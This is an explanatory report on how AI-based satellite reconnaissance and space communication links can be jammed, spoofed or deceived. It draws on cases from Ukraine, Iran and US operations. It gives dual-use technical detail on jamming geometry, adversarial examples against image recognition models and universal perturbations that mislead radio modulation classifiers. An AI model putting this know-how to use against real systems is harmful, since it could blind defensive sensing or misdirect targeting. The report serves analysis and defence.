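# How AI-driven reconnaissance satellites and space electronic warfare can be jammed, deceived or degraded, and what follows for strategic stability

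## What satellite autonomy does and where it can be attacked

Reconnaissance satellites photograph the ground, map it with radar and record radio transmissions. Armed forces use them for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which means collecting and interpreting information about an adversary, such as by counting aircraft on a runway, following ships or watching for missile launches. For decades people interpreted nearly all the data, and ground controllers decided where each satellite should point. Software now does a growing share of both jobs. Satellite-based autonomy means software, on a satellite or on the ground, that interprets satellite data or controls satellites with little human input. Much of it relies on machine learning, in which a program (the "model") derives its rules from examples.

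The main reason for the change is the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, which sells satellite images, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The figure comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Satellites are also targets. Electronic warfare means using radio energy to disrupt or deceive an opponent's systems, and protecting one's own. Counterspace is a wider term for any means of disrupting, deceiving, damaging or destroying satellites, their links or their ground systems. Machine learning gives an attacker a new target, because the model can produce wrong results from the data even when the satellite and its links work perfectly.

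### From the scene to the decision

Most imaging satellites fly in low Earth orbit, between a few hundred and about 2,000 km up. At 500 km, a satellite circles the planet in about 94 minutes and sees any one place for only a few minutes at a time, so watching a place constantly takes many satellites. A satellite in geostationary orbit, at 36,000 km according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, circles above the equator once a day and so stays over the same spot. That suits communications and missile warning, but the satellite's distance from Earth is a disadvantage.

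Because radio power ratios are so large, engineers compare signal strengths in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which a power ratio R becomes 10 × log₁₀ R. Ten decibels is a factor of ten, 30 dB a factor of a thousand, and 3 dB roughly a factor of two. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so a transmitter 36,000 km away delivers about one five-thousandth of the power it would deliver from 500 km, a difference of 37 dB. Much of electronic warfare depends on this effect of distance, because a weak jammer near a receiver can drown out a strong satellite far away.

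When a satellite photographs a naval port, its sensor turns light from the ships into numbers. An onboard computer compresses the image and attaches the time, the satellite's position and the camera's direction, which are needed to place the image on a map. A radio or laser link carries the file towards a ground station. Software there aligns the image with a map, and a recognition model draws boxes around whatever it classifies as a ship. Other programs combine these detections with intercepted signals and older records. An analyst checks some or all of the result, and a commander decides what to do. Commands, software updates and new models also travel up to the satellite by radio, so an attacker who can forge them can compromise the system without tampering with an image.

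| Stage | What happens there | Where an attack enters |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects reflect light or radar, or transmit | Camouflage, decoys, patterns that confuse a model |
| Sensor | Camera, radar or radio receiver makes a record | Dazzling (temporarily overwhelming an optical sensor with light), interference with radar, false emissions |
| Onboard computer | Software stores, filters or interprets data and steers the satellite | False navigation signals, malicious code, compromised components |
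| Radio link | Data go down, commands and updates go up | Jamming (overpowering the wanted signal), spoofing (supplying false signals or data that the receiver accepts as real) |
| Ground systems and model | Software maps, classifies and merges the data | Network intrusion, poisoning (corrupting training data or model updates) |
| Human decision | Analysts review, commanders act | Errors from earlier stages, or more alerts than people can check |

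### Missing data and false data

Loss of availability means the user gets no data, because a jammer has cut the link or a laser has dazzled the camera. Loss of integrity means the user gets wrong data and believes it.

People usually notice missing data quickly, because an expected picture fails to arrive or a receiver loses its signal. They may not know whether an enemy, a fault or a solar storm is to blame, but they know what they lack and can try another satellite or wait. With a false picture, the file opens, the time stamp looks right and the model's confidence score is high, so people have no reason to look elsewhere. The error comes to light only if somebody compares the picture with an independent source that the attacker has not also compromised. *Silent Signals* (Opinio Juris, 2026), an essay on the law of electronic warfare, describes spoofing as cheap, reversible and hard to detect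 or attribute, and as more serious when it reaches a satellite's command link than when it misleads a user's receiver.

Technical checks are of limited help. A checksum, a short number that a computer calculates from a file, can show whether the file has changed since it was written, but not whether its contents were true.

Missing data can lead to false beliefs. If an adversary blocks new images of a site, analysts may rely on last month's and be wrong about what is there now. A partly dazzled camera may return an image in which a vehicle in a field isn't visible, and the model will then record the field as empty.

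### How recognition models err

A model can fail to mark something that is there (a missed detection) or mark something that is not (a false alarm). If operators raise the confidence required for an alert, they get fewer false alarms but more missed detections. When the objects are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real finds. Suppose a model searches 10,000 image tiles, ten of which contain a missile launcher. It finds nine of the ten and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the empty tiles. That makes about 100 false alarms and nine real finds, so only about one alert in twelve shows a launcher. An adversary can cause more missed detections by hiding launchers, or more false alarms by scattering objects that look like them.

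An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the textbook version, the attacker starts with an image x that the model f classifies correctly and looks for a change δ, too small for a person to notice, such that f(x + δ) differs from f(x). Finding δ is easiest in a white-box attack, where the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to x raise the model's error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters, but can learn from the model's outputs on test inputs or build a substitute model and hope that whatever fools it will also fool the original.

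Most military models run on closed networks, and an outsider may be unable even to send them test inputs. An attacker also cannot normally edit the pixels without breaking into the data chain. The remaining option is to alter the scene itself, which the camera views from hundreds of kilometres away, in weather and light that nobody controls. Laboratory results that assume white-box access and unrestricted pixel edits are therefore close to an upper bound on what an adversary could do in the field.

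### What runs in orbit and what runs on the ground

Conventional Earth-observation satellites send raw images down for data centres to process. Analysing them on board can cut the delay from hours to minutes, according to The Next Web's article on the imaging company Planet. *Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) traces machine learning on satellites back to NASA's Earth Observing-1, launched in 2000. Phi-Sat-1, a small European satellite from 2020, used a neural network to detect clouds so that it could send down only the useful images. CogniSAT-6, from 2024, combined ship detection with control over where the satellite looks.

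Their own flight went further, since the satellite both trained its model and acted on its output. The spacecraft was a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard ten-centimetre units, in this case six, with a thermal camera and a commercial Nvidia processor. The model's task was segmentation, which here meant deciding which pixels of a thermal image belong to the Moon. On the ground, the team trained a small network to imitate a larger one, prepared labels for 40 Moon images and sent the labels up. The satellite then used them to train the network in about 13 minutes. The network scored above 0.9 on a scale from 0, where the predicted and true outlines do not overlap, to 1, where they coincide.

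The team then used the network to steer the satellite. The network located the Moon in each frame, a filter estimated its position and motion, and the attitude control system turned the satellite to centre the Moon in the picture. The team ran 12 experiments over about a year. Seven attempted this closed-loop tracking, and the first five of those went badly. In November 2025 the code crashed, and in December the filter diverged. In early January the satellite kept swinging past its target, partly because a buffer was feeding the network stale frames and partly because someone had mistakenly set a gain that commanded turns twice as large as they should have been. The team corrected both problems and doubled the frame rate. In the last two runs, on 26 and 30 January 2026, the average error over the first three minutes was about 7 and 14 pixels, compared with an average of 580 in the worst earlier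 run.

Without any attack, a wrong setting and a few old frames made this satellite move, with no analyst in between. Lupu and colleagues attributed the remaining small wobble to noise in the segmentation. The "onboard" learning also relied on labels from Earth, so bad data could still have entered from the ground. The file system checks a file for corruption only when a program reads it or during a full scan, so damage to unused files can go unnoticed between scans. Two full scans, six months apart, found no damage. This was a demonstration, and after a year in orbit the storage drive had been switched on for about 45 hours.

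Companies have begun doing similar work on images of the ground. On 25 March 2026 Planet's Pelican-4 photographed the airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and a model on board identified the aircraft. Planet called it one of the first times an imaging satellite had analysed its own pictures in this way, according to Via Satellite (2026). Planet Labs' *Planet Successfully Runs AI in Space* (2026) gives a detection accuracy of 80 per cent on raw imagery. That figure does not show how many aircraft the model missed or how many of its detections were false. More computing power is on the way. Jewett (2026), in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, reported on 1 December that Nvidia had redesigned its Vera Rubin AI platform for use in orbit. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) forms images from radar echoes by day or night and through cloud. The radar company Synspective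 still aims to demonstrate AI processing of SAR data on partner satellites, according to Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites*.

The public record of military satellite autonomy consists largely of experiments. The Space Development Agency, which is building a large US military network in low orbit, describes a testbed called POET on a commercially operated satellite, whose software is meant to merge data and recognise targets in orbit. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (August 2026) reported a test of a defence company's piloting software on a low-orbit satellite.

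The large operational programmes still rely heavily on ground systems. The Space Development Agency's Tranche 1 is to have 154 operational satellites at about 1,000 km, 126 to relay data and 28 to track missiles. Two operations centres in the United States will run them, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Space Development Agency completes successful launch of First Tranche 1 satellite*. Delivery is uncertain enough that *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, told the agency to be more realistic and open about the risks. For a planned system that will track aircraft from space, Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, assigns the AI that filters clutter and finds targets to ground processing. FORGE, which Space Systems Command is developing for missile warning and tracking, is also a ground system. Classified satellites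 may do more processing on board. On the public evidence, though, the models that an adversary would most like to fool mostly run on the ground, using data from sensors in orbit.

### Satellites and AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, used such a ground-based chain on a large scale. Its core was Palantir's Maven Smart System software. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 12 March that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Vision models find possible targets in satellite and drone feeds and put a yellow box around each on the user's screen. People are supposed to validate the labels. According to CSIS, 179 data sources fed the system at US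 Central Command in 2024, and more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before Maven. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days.

These figures measure speed and volume. Neither CSIS nor Klare gives an error rate for the recognition models.

On the first day, a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had been part of the military base next door until a fence separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), which draws on the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the site went on to the target list. Whether AI contributed is unclear. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was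 the likelier cause, while Defense One argues that targeting had become too fast for staff to verify. Either way, this was an integrity failure without an attacker, in which people acted on an outdated record that looked like any other. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. This adds a check, but the model doing the checking can also be wrong.

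*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months into the war, with Iran still fighting, former officials said the systems had largely done what their designers intended.

### What states have built and what they have used

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) surveys the means of attack from open sources. It covers 13 countries: the United States, Russia, China, India, Australia, France, Germany, Iran, Israel, Japan, North Korea, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It sorts their programmes into five categories:

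- co-orbital systems, satellites that manoeuvre close to other satellites
- direct-ascent weapons, missiles that climb from the Earth to hit a satellite
- electronic warfare
- directed energy, chiefly lasers
- cyber operations

In CSIS's panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Victoria Samson, one of the report's editors, called its colour-coded ratings "kind of a gut check". She said nearly all 13 countries have some electronic warfare capability, but only the United States, Russia, China and India have carried out destructive anti-satellite tests. Those tests produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

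States have used only non-destructive means against space systems in active conflicts. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) gives examples. Iran spoofed terminals of the Starlink satellite internet service during protests in January 2026 and briefly cut its population off. In the war in Ukraine, the two sides carried out 161 cyber operations against the space sector between February 2022 and March 2025. Some were clumsy. When the Finnish radar-satellite company ICEYE agreed to supply Ukraine with images, a pro-Russian group called for an attack on the company but published the address of a European Space Agency website instead.

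Open sources limit what the survey can establish, especially about China. Its editors found some evidence that China has deployed electronic weapons but no public evidence that it has used them in military operations. The Secure World Foundation stopped collecting information on 28 February 2026, the day the Iran war began, so its finding covers neither that war nor the on-orbit weapons whose deployment SatNews' *U.S. Space Force Deploys On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (2026) reported in September. Samson told reporters that jamming is spreading both inside and outside armed conflicts, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises*.

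## Jamming the links between satellites, users and ground stations

A radio link is often the easiest part of the chain to attack, because the adversary only has to create enough interference in the right receiver and needs no access to the satellite, its images or the model. The uplink carries commands and users' data from the ground to a receiver on the satellite, and the downlink carries images and messages back to receivers on the ground.

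### The jamming-to-signal ratio

What counts is how strong the interference is at the receiver compared with the wanted signal. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S, and it follows from geometry. Take a transmitter of power P whose antenna concentrates that power towards the receiver by a factor G, the antenna's gain. At distance d it produces a power density of PG/(4πd²). The receiving antenna collects power in proportion to its own gain, g, in that direction. If the jammer (j) and the wanted transmitter (s) use the same frequency, the constants cancel:

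J/S = (Pⱼ/Pₛ) × (Gⱼ/Gₛ) × (gⱼ/gₛ) × (dₛ/dⱼ)²

In decibels the multiplication becomes addition, and the distance term becomes 20 × log₁₀(dₛ/dⱼ).

If a satellite 550 km from a ground receiver and a jammer 10 km from it transmit with the same power and antenna gain, the jammer's signal arrives 55² = 3,025 times stronger (34.8 dB), because the satellite is 55 times farther away. A receiving antenna that is about 35 dB less sensitive towards the jammer than towards the satellite offsets this difference, so it receives the two signals at about equal strength.

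A user is still badly off when the signal is as strong as the jamming. When jamming outweighs all other noise, Shannon's formula gives the maximum data rate as C = B × log₂(1 + S/J), where B is the bandwidth and S/J is the ratio of signal power to jamming power at the receiver. With 100 MHz of bandwidth, the maximum is about 48 kilobits per second without any antenna rejection of the jamming, 100 megabits per second with 35 dB of rejection and 670 megabits per second with 55 dB. Real receivers do worse, and many lose the signal altogether while the theoretical maximum is still well above zero.

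### Uplink and downlink

A downlink jammer has the advantage of being closer to the receiver than the satellite is. But the satellite is usually high in the sky while a ground jammer sits near the horizon, so a good antenna can distinguish their signals by direction. The jammer also needs a line of sight to the receiver. That is easy to get near a front line, where soldiers use small terminals, but hard when the target is a ground station a thousand kilometres to the rear.

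The situation is reversed on the uplink. A user and a jammer in the same area are both about 550 km from a satellite overhead, so the jammer has almost no distance advantage and needs more power or a bigger dish than it would on the downlink. But the two also lie in nearly the same direction from the satellite. A jammer 5 km from the user is only about half a degree away, roughly the width of the full Moon, so the satellite's antenna has trouble rejecting the jammer's signal without also rejecting the user's.

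*Adaptive Detection of On-Orbit Jamming for Securing GEO Satellite Links* (2024) describes a similar tradeoff, in which uplink jamming takes considerable power and detailed knowledge of the signal but can disrupt service for all of a satellite's users. The paper focuses on a jammer that is itself a satellite in geostationary orbit. Such a jammer regains the advantage of being close to its target, which amounts to 51 dB when the jammer is 100 km from the target satellite and the ground station is 36,000 km away. *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features for Satellite Multi-Orbit Proximity Threat* (2025) simulates this kind of attack and represents its covert form as short, sparse bursts, which an operator could easily mistake for a fault.

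A jammer on the ground can interfere with a satellite's uplink only while the satellite is above the jammer's horizon. For a satellite at 550 km, the jammer must be within about 2,600 km of the point beneath it. An enemy jammer can therefore interfere with a reconnaissance satellite's uplink while the satellite passes over or near enemy territory, but not while it passes over a ground station on the other side of the world. A geostationary satellite stays in view of the same jammer all day.

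### What a lost link does to autonomy

A satellite without a link keeps carrying out its existing instructions because nobody can send it new ones. If yesterday's orders were to photograph a harbour, it will photograph the harbour again, even if the fleet left overnight. Its recognition model also becomes outdated. When the adversary repaints its vehicles or fields a new decoy, engineers on the ground can retrain the model but cannot install it. Even a partial loss of the link disrupts model updates, because command links are often slow. A 10-megabyte model takes more than 13 minutes to send at 100 kilobits per second, which is longer than a typical pass over a ground station.

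When the downlink is jammed, imagery arrives late or not at all. Onboard processing can help a great deal, as long as some of the link survives. The figures below assume that interference has cut a downlink from 400 megabits per second to 400 kilobits per second.

| What the satellite sends | Size | Normal link | Degraded link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 1 gigabyte | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
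| Small picture of one detected ship | 100 kilobytes | 0.002 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Text report with type, place and time | 1 kilobyte | 0.00002 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

Sending the full image would take about 40 eight-minute passes. The text report would get through in any brief gap in the jamming. A satellite that both detects ships and chooses where to look could also keep following a ship without instructions from the ground, partly making up for the missing tasking.

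Onboard processing doesn't help when the link is completely dead, because even a short report needs a working channel. It also can't update the satellite when the commander's priorities change. Short reports also give analysts little to check. In the earlier example of a search for missile launchers, only about one alert in twelve was real, and analysts who receive just a line of text for each can't tell which ones are. Sending the small picture as well is a reasonable compromise, though the model still determines what is left out.

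### Russia's jammers against Starlink

Ukraine offers the most detailed public case. Its forces use Starlink to fly "mid-strike" drones against supply lines and air defences dozens of kilometres behind the front, and they had considered the link largely immune to jamming. *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* (Hunder, 2026), a July Reuters report from the Zaporizhzhia region, describes a Russian system called Volna Kupol Garant that destabilises the connection over about 20 square km, which would be a radius of about 2.5 km if the area is a circle. Ukraine had detected about ten of the systems. The 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment had taken part in operations that hit two of them, one within hours of its discovery.

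All of this information comes from Ukrainian sources. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, provided the area and the count, and the regiment's own officers reported the strikes. Reuters could not independently verify the Russian tactics, and neither SpaceX nor Russia's defence ministry commented. The Russian account is even less well sourced, as TASS's *Russia begins mass production of Volna Kupol Garant EW system*, from August, relies on one unnamed defence-industry source.

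The two sides do agree on the method, which is uplink jamming. Beskrestnov described dishes that track a passing satellite and transmit interference at it, which stops ordinary terminals from getting through. He said eight dishes were enough, according to The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026). The TASS source likewise said that a narrow beam blinds the satellites' receiving antennas but does not jam ground terminals.

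They disagree about scale. The TASS source said that several devices can shut down a region and that Russia could decide to shut down Starlink worldwide. Jammers on Russian soil could not do that worldwide, because most of the network's satellites are below their horizon at any moment. The source also said that the beam makes satellites' onboard systems fail. But a Ukrainian crew commander told Reuters that his unit's drones flew without problems as soon as the unit had struck one of the jammers, which suggests that the interference ends with the transmission and does no lasting damage.

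Cost is another limit. The Insider puts one system at about $1.5 million, and Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told it that a drone could simply fly around a jammer with a 2.5 km range. Covering all the territory Russia holds in Ukraine, about a fifth of the country or roughly 120,000 square km, would take some 6,000 systems and $9 billion. Russia does not need that much coverage. Anton Zemlianyi, an analyst at the Ukrainian Security and Cooperation Center, expected the system to protect critical sites, and a drone attacking a fixed target such as a fuel depot cannot avoid a jammer placed beside it. Both he and Samuel Bendett of the US research organisation CNA accepted that the system had worked on parts of the front.

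The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 28, 2026* (2026) interprets the publicity as an attempt to dissuade the United States from letting Ukraine use Starlink over Russia. Still, by November Beskrestnov was warning that Russia was fielding more jammers and camouflaging them, according to Mukhina (2026), in *The days are long gone when EW complex looked like six trailers*. He now estimated that each covered 25 square km, which raises the radius to only 2.8 km. A week later Ukraine reported hitting another jammer in occupied Donetsk, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit a Russian Starlink jammer in occupied Donetsk Oblast*. Bendett had called the system a "powerful beacon," since it has to transmit to work and Ukraine can locate the source of the signal.

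A bad link does not prove jamming, though. In the same month Volodymyr Zelensky said that Starshield, SpaceX's service for government and military users, was cutting out above 161 km/h along the whole front and over occupied territory. Interceptor drones could no longer fly fast enough to catch Russian jet-powered drones, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026). The consistent speed threshold suggests a network setting rather than interference. In December it was still disputed who had set it and whether they had done so on purpose. Vivdych's *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, while Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue. An army that relies on a company's satellites can lose its link without enemy action and may not be able to tell why.

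### Iran's interference with Starlink

Iran's case is better measured, although the measurements come from volunteers and activists working under a blackout. On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, the government brought internet traffic almost to a standstill. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) shows that about 98 per cent of the country's routed addresses stayed visible from outside, so the authorities had mostly filtered traffic at the edge of the network instead of disconnecting it. Starlink terminals bypass that edge, so the authorities used radio interference against them and searched houses for them.

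Filterwatch's *Starlink's Resilience Despite Interference While Iran Moves Toward a Sustainable Isolation* (2026) found that terminals in parts of Tehran were losing 10 to 40 per cent of their data packets, depending on the hour and the neighbourhood, while other areas had no trouble. Specialists suspected vehicle-mounted or portable jammers. CircleID quotes the digital-rights researcher Amir Rashidi giving a higher figure of more than 80 per cent, which Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* (2026) traces to anonymous reports from users in Iran. Those users may well be right about the worst hours, but nobody has published measurements that confirm the figure.

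The effect of such losses depends on what people are sending. Software resends a missing packet until it arrives. If each attempt fails independently 40 per cent of the time, only 1 packet in 100 is still missing after five attempts. At 80 per cent, it is 1 in 3. Resending takes time, which only delays a short message but makes a video call unusable. This is why people in Tehran could send messages but not make video calls at 40 per cent loss (Euronews, 2026). A military user could send a target's coordinates over the same link, but not live video from a drone.

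False GPS signals probably caused some of the loss. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) reports that data from one terminal, with 20 to 22 per cent loss, pointed to spoofing. A software update then cut the loss to 10 per cent, although connections stayed unstable and Iran kept adjusting its methods, a group of Iranian Starlink users said in a Washington Times article by Cockayne (2026). SpaceX could adapt by updating its software, whereas Iran had to keep moving equipment around a city.

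### American satellite jammers

The United States builds ground-based jammers of its own. The oldest, the Counter Communications System, is a large dish that became operational in 2020. Its successor, Meadowlands, is lighter and more mobile, and the U.S. Space Force (2026) accepted it for operations on 8 June. The Remote Modular Terminal is smaller and cheaper, fits in a container, and can be operated from another continent. Bloomberg Government's *Space Force to Use Three Jammers to Blunt Chinese Satellites* (2025) describes both newer systems as weapons for temporarily jamming Chinese and Russian reconnaissance satellites.

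In 2024 the Space Force had funding for around 160 remote jamming terminals and expected to need as many as 200, according to Defense News' *New US Space Force jammers aim to disrupt China's SATCOM signals* (2024). By October 2026 it had deployed the first 24 around the world, according to Aviation Week's *New USSF Remote Satellite Jammers Coming Off Production Line*. It was also preparing to hire contractors to support up to 56 jamming systems abroad, SpaceNews' *Space Force plans wider global deployment of satellite jammers* (2026) reports.

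The United States has also used jammers in combat. The U.S. Space Force credits its electronic-warfare crews with creating a "silence zone" that halted Iranian communications while American bombers flew in and out during Operation Midnight Hammer, the strikes of June 2025. Its statement does not name the equipment, and Meadowlands entered service only a year later. In *The Space Force Showed Us Its Weapons Used in Iran and Venezuela*, a Wall Street Journal report by Holliday (2026), a sergeant describes jamming satellites to protect the troops who seized President Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Hours later, he had orders to pack up and leave for the Middle East within 72 hours. The Jerusalem Post's *US Space Force weapons reportedly played key role against Venezuela, Iran*, which summarises the Journal's reporting, adds that crews deployed remote terminals for both operations.

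These accounts establish that the United States used the weapons, but they provide little evidence of how well the weapons worked. Outside measurements exist for Tehran but not for either operation, and the service that describes the success is also asking for more jammers.

The US military tracks down enemy transmitters much as Ukraine does. Its Bounty Hunter system locates interference. According to Breaking Defense's *How US military space operators are likely aiding the fight in Iran* (2026), US Space Command can supply the data needed to pinpoint Iranian jammers for a strike.

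### How defenders reply

Frequency hopping lowers J/S by reducing the jamming power on the channel in use. The sender and receiver switch together among many channels in a secret order. A jammer that doesn't know the order must spread its power over all of them, and with 1,000 channels each receives a thousandth of it, a loss of 30 dB. If the jammer concentrates on 100 channels instead, it disrupts about a tenth of the transmissions, which error-correcting codes can usually repair. A link that occupies one channel in a thousand at any moment carries far less data than the whole band could, so hopping suits commands and short reports better than raw imagery. Machine learning can help choose which channels to avoid.

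Null steering uses a receiving antenna made of an array of small elements, which pick up the same signal at slightly different moments. A processor shifts and adds the copies so that whatever arrives from the jammer's direction cancels out. On the downlink this can supply much of the 35 dB in the example above. On the uplink it is harder when the jammers are near the user, because the satellite receives both from almost the same direction. Jia, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming*, simulated one satellite at 550 km and a ring of four dish jammers around the user. With a wide ring, the satellite cancelled the jammers with little loss of the user's signal. As the ring shrank, the nulls began to cancel the user's signal too, and within about 5 km the link was effectively unusable. The 2.5 km radius that Beskrestnov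 gives for the Russian system is inside that distance, although the simulation used generic antennas and the match may be chance.

Adding satellites made the link harder to jam. Jia and colleagues simulated a single powerful jamming dish 1 km from the user, pointed at the nearest satellite. If the user could reach only that satellite, capacity was close to zero. With three satellites linked by laser and processing their signals jointly, capacity exceeded 7.5 bits per second per hertz more than half the time, and with five it reached up to 11. The dish could point at only one satellite, so the user's array sent its power to the others. A jammer with an array that could divide its power among the satellites was harder to counter, but five satellites still raised capacity substantially. The simulation assumes that satellites hundreds of kilometres apart can align their signals precisely and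 that the user knows the jammer's radio channel, and real networks would first have to meet both conditions.

Laser crosslinks can also protect reconnaissance data on its way to the ground. A satellite can pass its images to a neighbour by a narrow beam of light, which a radio jammer cannot affect, and the neighbour can send them down where there is no jamming. This does not help a soldier whose terminal must still reach the first satellite by radio.

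Using several orbits gives an attacker more to jam, since a dish tracking low satellites does not affect a geostationary one on another frequency. But the geostationary link starts with a much weaker signal, so it is a fallback for small amounts of data. The U.S. Space Force is paying for several of these protections. *Space Force picks 5 firms to demo anti-jam satellite communications* (Albon, 2025) reports that it has awarded $437.7 million for the first satellites of an anti-jam constellation called Protected Tactical Satcom-Global, which it hoped to launch by 2028. *Space Force invests in resilient multi-vendor architecture* (U.S. Space Force) describes a further plan to join different companies' satellites in one network, so that no single supplier can take the whole link down. This would protect against disputes like the one over Starshield as well as against jamming.

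### Whether jamming is enough

In *You cannot jam your way to space superiority*, Christopher Stone (2026) doubts that jamming can decide a war in space, because an opponent can change frequencies, switch to other sensors or move its spacecraft, and a jammed satellite survives and can be used again. He argues that an American force built mainly around disruption would face Chinese and Russian forces able to destroy satellites. He also thinks deterrence requires an adversary to believe it could lose its own satellites. He wants physical weapons and cyber operations alongside jammers, as well as better intelligence.

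The U.S. Space Force argues for reversible means by saying that the remote terminals disrupt a link temporarily, create no debris, and are cheap enough to field in large numbers. Debris is a hazard to everyone who uses low orbit, including the attacker. A jammed satellite also works again when the transmission stops, which leaves room to back down, though reversibility alone does not make the interference lawful.

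Much of the disagreement is about what the weapon is for. A jammer is the better tool for protecting bombers for an hour or a raiding party for a night, because that requires only temporary silence in one place. Stone is talking about control of space throughout a war against a major power, and the record in Ukraine partly supports him, since both sides have adapted to jamming and neither has gained a decisive result from it. But a drone strike on trailers on the ground ended the interference, and no one had to destroy anything in orbit. Stone also says that large constellations make American satellites harder to destroy. The same would be true of Chinese ones, and shooting them down one at a time would be slow and create debris.

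His argument is stronger when the satellite is itself a weapon. Jamming can stop such a satellite only if it needs instructions from the ground at the critical moment. A satellite that does more of its own flying and targeting gives a jammer less to interrupt.

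## Machine learning in jamming and anti-jamming

Ordinary frequency hopping follows a preset sequence, and a simple jammer interferes on the frequencies its operator has set. Machine learning can make both adaptive. A trained classifier can identify the type of signal a receiver has picked up. Software trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error, can choose the next frequency, beam direction or transmitting power. Jammers and their targets can both use these methods, so each side can try to predict the other's choices or fool its classifier.

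### Classifying a received signal

Modulation puts bits onto a radio wave by changing the wave's strength, frequency or phase (its position in its cycle). Binary phase-shift keying uses two phases and carries one bit at a time, while quadrature phase-shift keying uses four and carries two. The type of modulation gives an intelligence satellite a clue to who is transmitting and helps a jammer decide whether a signal is worth jamming.

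To classify a signal, the receiver measures the wave, often millions of times a second, and stores each measurement as two numbers that give the wave's strength and phase. Software scales the numbers to a standard size. A neural network then calculates a score for each type of modulation, and the type with the highest score becomes the label. An automated system may immediately record or jam the signal based on that label.

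The networks in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) distinguish six types of signal. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a public dataset of 24 types. Without any attack, it was right 82.5 per cent of the time when the signal was more than 10 dB above the noise, and 51.2 per cent when the two were equally strong. Guessing would have scored about 4 per cent. The lower accuracy on weak signals matters because a satellite listening from hundreds of kilometres away will often receive them.

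### Misleading the classifier

A sender can hide a transmission from an enemy's jammer by adding an extra signal that makes the enemy's classifier mislabel it, so the jammer doesn't switch on. This is the radio version of an adversarial example. The added signal must be weak enough that the intended receiver can still decode the message. The sender may want any wrong label or a particular one. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) gives the example of making quadrature phase-shift keying look like binary phase-shift keying.

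The strongest attacks calculate a different extra signal for each stretch of the transmission, which is too slow for a live link. Sandler and colleagues instead calculated a single signal in advance, called a universal perturbation, that works on almost any input. In tests between two radios 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart, it cut the classifier's accuracy substantially, whereas random noise of the same strength had little effect. Moving the radios from the shortest to the longest distance weakened the received signal by 11.8 dB but changed the accuracy by less than 1 per cent, with or without the attack.

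The perturbation barely affected the intended receiver. In the decoding tests it was 14 dB weaker than the wanted signal, or about 4 per cent of its power, and it raised the share of wrong bits by less than 1 per cent compared with equally strong noise. Ordinary jamming requires a far higher jamming-to-signal ratio. The perturbation also worked when sent from a separate, unsynchronised transmitter, though somewhat less well, so one device could hide several nearby radios that cannot alter their own signals.

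The test conditions favoured the attack. A cable joined the two radios' clocks, so their frequencies matched, and the team transmitted only signals that started out more than 25 dB above the noise. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.6 km a second, which shifts the frequency of a 5 GHz signal by up to about 120 kHz. The shift differs for transmitters at different places on the ground.

Noise is another obstacle. In the team's simulations, enough added noise made the universal perturbation ineffective, although attacks tailored to each signal still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. If a satellite's signal arrives 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation 14 dB below the signal is 4 dB below the noise.

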